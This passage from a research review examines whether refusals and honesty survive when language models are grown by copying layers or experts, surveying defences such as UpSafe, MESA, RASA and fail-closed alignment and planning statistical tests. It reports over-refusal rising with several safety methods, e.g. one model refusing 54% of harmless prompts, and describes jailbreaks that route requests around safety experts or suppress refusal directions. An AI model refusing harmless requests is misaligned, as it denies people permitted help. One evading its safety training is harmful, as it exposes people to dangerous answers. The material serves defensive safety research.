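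The drift measure would need some adjustment for a grown model. Suppose expert A and its copy each start with a weight of 0.4 and expert B has 0.2. If the weights for A and its copy become 0.7 and 0.1, the drift is 0.33, even though the output hasn't changed if the two are still identical. A developer could avoid this false alarm by adding the two weights before measuring drift, which would give 0. Once the copies differ, however, the combined measure would miss a shift in weight from a copy that refuses to one that doesn't. The developer therefore needs both the separate and combined measures, along with a test of how each copy behaves.

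### Why these results do not isolate the effect of copying

To find out whether copying makes refusals easier or harder to lose, researchers would have to give the same further training to a grown model and an ungrown version of it. None of these studies did so. Qwen1.5-MoE's developer upcycled it from a dense model, but its safety training came after growth, and Kim and colleagues did not test the dense model for comparison.

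Yan and colleagues came closest, with four dense models and a related MoE model for each. After the same training on GSM8K, the rates of harmful answers changed by:

| Dense model | Change in points | Related MoE model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +8.70 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.05 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | +5.75 | Phi-3.5-MoE | +0.67 |
| Mistral-7B | +11.28 | Mixtral-8x7B | +14.18 |
| OLMo2-1B | +0.29 | OLMoE | −0.42 |

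The MoE models did better on average, with a rise of 3.60 points compared with 6.51 for their counterparts, though Mixtral was an exception. But the two models in each pair differ in size and were trained separately, so the table can't show whether having experts caused the difference, let alone whether copied experts would have the same effect.

The difference in training length also makes these results hard to apply to grown models. Guo and colleagues used as few as 100 examples, and the chemistry experiment used 60,000, whereas a developer may train a grown model on tens of billions of tokens. Longer training gives refusals more time to fade, but it may also use a lower learning rate and more varied text.

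Identical training would still affect the two models differently. In the earlier example of copied neurons, one step of the Adam optimizer can change the combined output of two copies twice as much as the output of a single neuron. A grown model might therefore lose refusals sooner only because its behavior changes faster. To separate this from other effects of copying, researchers would also have to compare the two models at points where they have learned the new material equally well.

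## What have tests on grown models found, and how can safety be kept?

No published study appears to have measured how well refusals or honesty survive ordinary growth by copying. The closest is a test of UpSafe, the method from Sun, Xu and colleagues that adds safety experts to a dense model. They compared each model's safety before and after growth, but gave the copies safety training instead of ordinary training.

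### Copies trained for safety

Sun, Xu and colleagues started with six public post-trained models. In each model, they chose the three layers whose probes best separated harmful requests from harmless ones. They added a router and three copies of the MLP to each of these layers, giving it four experts including the original. The selected experts' weights sum to 1, so by the algebra for sparse upcycling, the grown model matches its parent exactly until training begins.

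Training had two stages. The first froze the original MLPs, blocked the routers from selecting them, and trained the copies and routers on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers. The second froze all the experts and trained only the routers, on the same 1,000 requests and 915 harmless ones. If a router gives the three copies a combined weight of *p*, the second stage adds −ln *p* to the loss for a harmful request and −ln(1 − *p*) for a harmless one. With *p* = 0.7, it adds 0.36 for a harmful request and 1.20 for a harmless one. The router therefore learns to send harmful requests to the copies and harmless ones to the original.

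For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the results were:

| Version | Average safety on four sets of requests | Safety on disguised requests | Harmless requests refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.79% | 65.2% | 6.4% | 71.24 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no copies | 84.28% | 77.6% | 9.2% | 63.78 |
| Copies, one training stage | 86.83% | 74.0% | 6.4% | 70.75 |
| UpSafe (copies, two stages) | 92.63% | 90.8% | 6.0% | 71.17 |

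The safety scores are generous because a language model rated the harm in each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as unsafe. All of the six models except Llama also refused more harmless requests after UpSafe. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, over-refusal rose from 3.6% to 18.0%.

The two middle rows come closest to isolating the effect of copying, because only one of the two models has copies. Across all six models, the version with copies and a single training stage averaged 0.2 points lower on safety than ordinary fine-tuning, ranging from 2.3 points worse to 2.6 points better. Copies alone therefore did not make the models safer. UpSafe's two-stage training added about 4 points on average and improved safety in every model. The copies did help with general ability, since the one-stage version scored higher on MMLU than ordinary fine-tuning in all six models.

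UpSafe also has a safety temperature setting, which shifts the routers' scores without changing any model weights. At 0, nearly all the routing weight goes to the original MLP, and at 1 it goes to the copies. Safety improved gradually as Sun, Xu and colleagues raised the setting. This fits the third prediction from the theory of duplicated genes, that safety depends on routing once the copies differ, although here the changed copies are the safer ones.

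These results show that copied MLPs can hold safe behavior and that a developer can add it without losing much general ability, but they don't show that safety survives ordinary growth. The copies were trained on the same behavior that the tests measured, while ordinary continued training may contain no refusals. UpSafe also copies MLPs in only three layers, freezes the originals and trains on fewer than 2,000 examples. To test whether safety survives, researchers would have to train the copies on something else, such as code, and then measure refusals.

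### Released models grown by copying

Developers have released several large models grown by copying, but they have reported little about how growth affects safety, mainly because they grew the models before safety training.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, describe a model that the South Korean company Upstage grew from Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers. They copied the model, removed the last eight layers from the original and the first eight from the copy, and joined the two. The resulting 48-layer model runs Mistral's layers 1 to 24, followed by its layers 9 to 32. It performed worse than Mistral 7B at first but recovered quickly with continued pretraining.

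Of the six benchmarks used to test the model, only TruthfulQA concerns truthfulness or safety. Mistral 7B scored 42.15, the grown model 45.04, and the grown model after post-training 71.43. The small rise with growth is mildly reassuring, but the grown model had also trained on more text, and the rise may reflect knowledge gained from it. A version post-trained only to follow instructions scored 57.93, and one trained further on preferred answers scored 71.71. Post-training raised the score about nine times as much as growth and continued pretraining did. If growth had lowered the score by a few points, the finished model's score would not have shown the loss.

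This way of growing a model copies the layers between 25% and 75% of the way through the stack. In the experiments by Zong and colleagues, the four-layer block that produced the most refusals was inside that range. Using the same method on a safety-trained model would probably copy much of what produces its refusals. But it would also feed the output of layer 24 into layer 9, which normally receives input that has passed through far fewer layers.

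In *Qwen2 Technical Report*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe Qwen2-57B-A14B, an MoE model grown from the dense model Qwen2-7B. They copied each MLP, shuffled its neurons, cut the copies into small experts, and replaced half of each expert's parameters with random values. They then trained the model on another 4.5 trillion tokens. The randomization would probably have damaged any refusals that the copied MLPs supported. They trained the model for safety later, using a set of more than 500,000 examples that also covered mathematics, code and other skills.

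Before post-training, the grown model scored 57.7 on TruthfulQA and Qwen2-7B scored 54.2. On the knowledge test MMLU, the scores were 76.5 and 70.3, so greater knowledge could again explain the higher truthfulness score. The report's table of safety results covers only the largest Qwen2 model (72 billion parameters), not the grown one.

*LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a much larger model, with 560 billion parameters. Its developers trained a 14-layer version on tens of billions of tokens, stacked two copies to make 28 layers, and trained the result on about 20 trillion tokens. If the first phase used 50 billion tokens, it was about 0.25% as long as the second. The model had not been trained to refuse requests when the developers copied its layers, so any later safety test measures what post-training achieved on a grown network.

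The report also suggests that training the smaller model for too long may make the larger one learn less from each token. Wang and colleagues found instead that grown MoE models were better when their parents had received more training. The two groups copied layers differently, which may explain the disagreement. This disagreement matters for safety because developers have little reason to grow a safety-trained model if early growth works best. If late growth works well, finished public models become attractive parents, and most have already had safety training.

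More recent work has improved the comparisons but still measures only ability. *DivMoE* (2026) turns a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters into an MoE model. It compares this model with a dense version trained on the same 540 billion tokens, which separates the effect of growth from that of extra training. The 15 benchmarks cover knowledge, reading, reasoning, mathematics and code, but not refusal or honesty. Wang and colleagues likewise judged their largest model, grown from 17 to 70 billion parameters, by its general ability.

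### Freezing the originals

A developer can limit the damage from continued training by freezing the original weights and training only the copies. The best-known example is LLaMA Pro, which Chengyue Wu and colleagues presented in 2024. They inserted eight copied layers into the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B and set the copies' output projections to zero, so the grown model initially produced exactly the same outputs as its parent. They then trained only the new layers on code and mathematics.

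Freezing the original weights doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its original behavior, because the new layers still add to the residual stream. In the earlier example, a model refused when a number *s* ended above 3. Suppose the original layers bring *s* to 4 for a harmful request. If the new layers learn to add −1.5, *s* ends at 2.5 and the model complies.

The main advantage is that the developer can undo the change. If tests show that refusals have weakened, removing the new layers restores the parent exactly, including its refusals. A developer could also try shrinking what the new layers add. In the example, halving their contribution gives 4 − 0.75 = 3.25, which is enough for a refusal. Shrinking the contribution would also weaken the new skills, and real layers interact in more complicated ways, so the developer would have to test each setting.

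Most of the evidence that freezing helps comes from tests of ability rather than safety. Cao and colleagues froze the original expert in each upcycled layer and kept the model's general scores intact, while ordinary training lowered them by about 15 points. LLaMA Pro started from a version of Llama 2 without safety training, so it had no trained refusals for freezing to protect.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, asked which half of a model to freeze during further training. They continued pretraining Qwen3-0.6B, an ungrown model with 0.6 billion parameters, on Chinese text and tested its knowledge on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam. The model averaged 29.40 when they trained only the first half of its layers, 26.62 when they trained all of them, and 25.39 when they trained only the second half. Guessing would score about 25 because each question has four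 options, so these low scores are weak support for a general rule.

Their rule might also be wrong for refusals. Zong and colleagues found the strongest refusal block in the first half of the network, which the rule would leave open to change. But the second half as a whole produced more refusals than the first, so freezing only one half would leave part of the mechanism unprotected.

### Spreading safety over more experts

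Sun, Huang and colleagues believe that safety in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model depends on a few experts. If so, an attacker can bypass it by steering a request toward other experts. The group's method, MESA, chooses additional experts, trains them on safe answers, and adjusts the router to use them for harmful requests.

Choosing which experts to change involves a trade-off. The experts most active on safety questions already handle them well, so they have little to gain. The least active experts have room to improve, but the router must change a lot before it selects them. Sun, Huang and colleagues prove that the necessary change in the router's weights grows at least in proportion to 1/√*p*, where *p* is the probability that the router selects the expert. The minimum change is therefore five times as large for an expert with a probability of 1% as for one with 25%. They also found that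 changing experts rarely used for general text harmed general ability most.

MESA therefore favors experts in between. It ranks the experts by how often a mixture of general and safety text activates them, with *f* = 0 for the most active and *f* = 100 for the least. The cost of choosing an expert is

C(*f*) = 1 / [(*f* + α)(100 − *f*)²],

where α is a constant that keeps the cost finite at *f* = 0. If α is small, the cost is lowest at about *f* = 33. An expert at *f* = 5 then costs about 3 times as much, and one at *f* = 90 about 16 times as much. A further term penalizes choices that depart too far from the router's usual pattern. The shape of this curve is partly a matter of judgment, because they chose the simplest formula with the properties they wanted.

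MESA was tested on two mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. On a hard set of jailbreak prompts, it raised DeepSeek-V2-Lite's share of safe replies from 43.4% to 90.9%, compared with 77.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 55.95 to 66.11 with MESA but fell to 16.15 with ordinary fine-tuning.

MESA's advantage was smaller on Qwen3-30B-A3B. It raised safe replies to the same prompts from 75.3% to 97.65%, but a standard form of reinforcement learning reached 94.4% and also preserved the GSM8K score. On both models, another method did better than MESA against PAIR, an attack that rewrites a request repeatedly until the model answers. Spreading safety over more experts is therefore not clearly the best defense in every case. The results also do not isolate the effect of spreading, because MESA changes both which weights are trained and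 how the router behaves.

Neither model is known to have been grown by copying. In principle, expert upcycling would suit MESA because it creates spare experts that a developer could train for safety. But the developer would have to rank the experts again after growth. If only some experts are copied, each copy takes some of its parent's tokens, so both parent and copy could rank below experts that used to be less active.

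### Repairing particular experts

*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, by Liang and colleagues, describes how ordinary safety training can reduce an MoE model's harmful answers by teaching the router to avoid the experts that produce them, without changing those experts. When Liang and colleagues restored the original routing after this training, the safety gains collapsed.

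If that finding holds generally, expert upcycling could make a model less safe even before any further training. The copies can push other experts out of the selection, and this change in routing could remove some refusals that depend on the router avoiding certain experts.

Their method, RASA, retrains the experts themselves. It uses pairs of prompts that ask for the same harmful thing, one in plain form that the model refuses and one in a disguised form that it answers. For each expert, it calculates

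Δ = share of disguised prompts that activate it − share of plain prompts that activate it.

If 40% of the disguised prompts and 10% of the plain ones activate an expert, Δ is 0.30. RASA keeps the router fixed while it trains the experts with the highest Δ to refuse. It then freezes the experts, trains the router to route the disguised prompts more like the plain ones, and repeats both steps. In one test on OLMoE, leaving out the router step raised over-refusal by 12 points because more harmless requests went to the experts that had learned to refuse.

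RASA identifies important experts by their involvement in successful jailbreaks, while MESA starts from how often safety questions and general text activate each expert. The two methods could select different experts in the same model, another sign that researchers do not yet agree on what a safety expert is.

Liang and colleagues report that OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B resisted single-message jailbreaks nearly perfectly after repair with RASA. Mixtral may be a grown model, since Yang, Yang and colleagues use it as an example of moving from a dense model, Mistral-7B, to an MoE model with experts of the same size. But the experiment tests a repair made long after any growth, and it has no ungrown model for comparison. A developer could use RASA on a grown model that has become easier to jailbreak, but it needs examples of both successful attacks and refusals, so it would not help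 with a model that no longer refuses anything.

### Building independent refusal pathways

The methods for MoE models change where safety is stored. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, by Coalson and Hong, instead describes a method that works on dense models and changes how many separate signals can trigger a refusal. They found that six jailbreak methods all weakened the main refusal direction, by up to 83%.

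The training method repeats three steps. It finds a direction in the residual stream whose removal stops the model from refusing, removes it along with all the directions found in earlier rounds, and trains the model to refuse without them. Suppose the stream for a harmful request is (4, 1, 2) and the first entry carries the refusal signal. Removing the signal gives (0, 1, 2), and the model must learn to refuse using the other two entries. If it learns to use the second, the next round removes that too, leaving (0, 0, 2). Each round uses 5,000 harmful requests with refusals, and 4,700 harmless prompts on which the model's answers must stay close to the original ones.

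After ten rounds on Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. Coalson and Hong also trained a version in which each round removed only the newest direction. That model also learned several refusal directions, but removing them one after another raised attack success to 97%. Having several directions is therefore not enough, because the model may need all of them together to refuse.

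Across five models and six attacks, the average attack success rate fell from about 28% to 1.6%. The best competing method reached 2.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Safety again came with more over-refusal. On average, the models refused about 20% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from about 8%, and Llama-2-7B refused the most, at 54%. These figures are rough because they come from only 50 prompts per model.

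None of the five models had been grown, and the main experiments tested jailbreaks rather than continued training. Guo and colleagues found that harmless training can leave the refusal signal in place while a stronger compliance signal overrides it. Several independent refusal signals might outweigh the compliance signal, or training might strengthen the compliance signal enough to override them all. A developer could test which happens by applying the method before growth and measuring refusals throughout later training.

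Two other protections, safety replay and SafeMoE's penalty on routing drift, are closer to what a developer needs because researchers tested them during further training. However, researchers did not test them on a grown model alongside the original model it was grown from.

### The comparison that is missing

A developer could measure how growth affects safety by making four copies of one safety-trained model and growing two of them by the same method. All four would then train on the same general text in the same order, with safety replay added for one grown copy and one ungrown copy.

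The following refusal rates are invented, but they show how to read the results if the parent refused 95% of harmful requests:

| Version | After general text only | After general text with safety replay |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrown | 90% | 95% |
| Grown | 80% | 94% |

Here, training alone lowers the refusal rate by 5 points, and growth lowers it by another 10. Safety replay prevents nearly all of both losses. Without replay, growth would have made no difference if both versions had fallen to 80%, and copying would have protected refusals if the grown version had stayed at 95%.

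The developer should test the grown model immediately after copying and then at regular intervals. The later tests also let the developer compare the models at points where they have learned the new material equally well. Function-preserving expansion leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so the first test only checks that the expansion was programmed correctly. Testing a second model grown with an approximate method, such as plain expert upcycling, would show whether the copying step itself reduces safety.

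Copying layers and copying experts need separate experiments. Wang and colleagues found that copying layers usually improved ability more, while copying experts disturbed the model less. A developer who looked only at benchmark scores would choose to copy layers, which might be more likely to weaken refusals.

The tests should cover plain harmful requests, disguised ones, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and honesty under pressure. *SafeStart* (2026) is a useful example of how to analyze the results, though it studies a different change, running MoE models with fewer active experts per token to save computation. One of the models it tests is the upcycled Qwen1.5-MoE. For each set of prompts, it counts how many replies changed from safe to harmful and how many changed from harmful to safe. It also counts how many of the newly harmful replies are broken text, and checks the results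 with a second classifier.

In nine control tests, the unmodified model both started and continued every reply, yet its attack success rate differed from the study's original result by up to 1.91 points. The difference was statistically significant in one of the nine. A difference of one or two points between a grown model and its parent could therefore come from the testing procedure.

### How many prompts a test needs

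Suppose the ungrown model refuses 95% of harmful requests and the grown one refuses 90%. That fall doubles the number of harmful requests that get an answer, so a developer would want to detect it. If each model receives its own random sample of prompts, the number needed for each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.90)²

= 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025 ≈ 430.

The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. A 90% chance requires about 580 prompts per model. With only 200, the test would miss the fall about half the time.

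Giving both models the same prompts is more efficient, because most prompts get the same result from both and only the changes matter. Suppose the grown model answers 6% of all prompts that the ungrown model refuses, and refuses 1% that the ungrown model answers. The refusal rate still falls by 5 points, but about 220 prompts are now enough. The developer would expect roughly 13 lost refusals and 2 gained ones. If growth had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur less than 1% of the time. This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which *SafeStart* also uses.

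The number of prompts needed depends on how often replies change for unrelated reasons. If the grown model stopped refusing 8% of the prompts and started refusing another 3%, the net fall would still be five percentage points, but the test would need about 340 prompts. Rewording one request several times also helps less than using different requests, because a model tends to respond to the rewordings in the same way.

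Testing at many points during training again raises the number of prompts needed, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. With ten tests, a simple correction lowers the threshold for each from 5% to 0.5%, which raises the 220 prompts to about 370. Measuring whether safety replay helps the grown model more than the ungrown one also takes more prompts, because it compares four refusal rates instead of two. If the refusal rate fell to 90% only in the grown model without replay, the developer would need about 730 prompts per model with separate samples.

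Testing honesty requires more prompts because many models score around 45% on MASK, and rates near 50% vary more from sample to sample than rates near 95%. To detect a fall from 45% to 40% with separate samples, a developer would need about 1,530 usable prompts per model, not counting those on which the model has no consistent belief.

Testing with more prompts cannot correct for differences between training runs. Two runs with the same settings but different random choices can end with different refusal rates. If those rates typically vary by 3 points (one standard deviation), the difference between a single grown model and a single ungrown one has a standard error of about 4.2 points, even with unlimited prompts, so a 5-point fall in the refusal rate could easily be chance. With five runs of each, the standard error drops to 1.9 points and the same fall becomes fairly convincing. Repeating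 the training would cost far more than the testing, which is a good reason to run the first comparison on small models.
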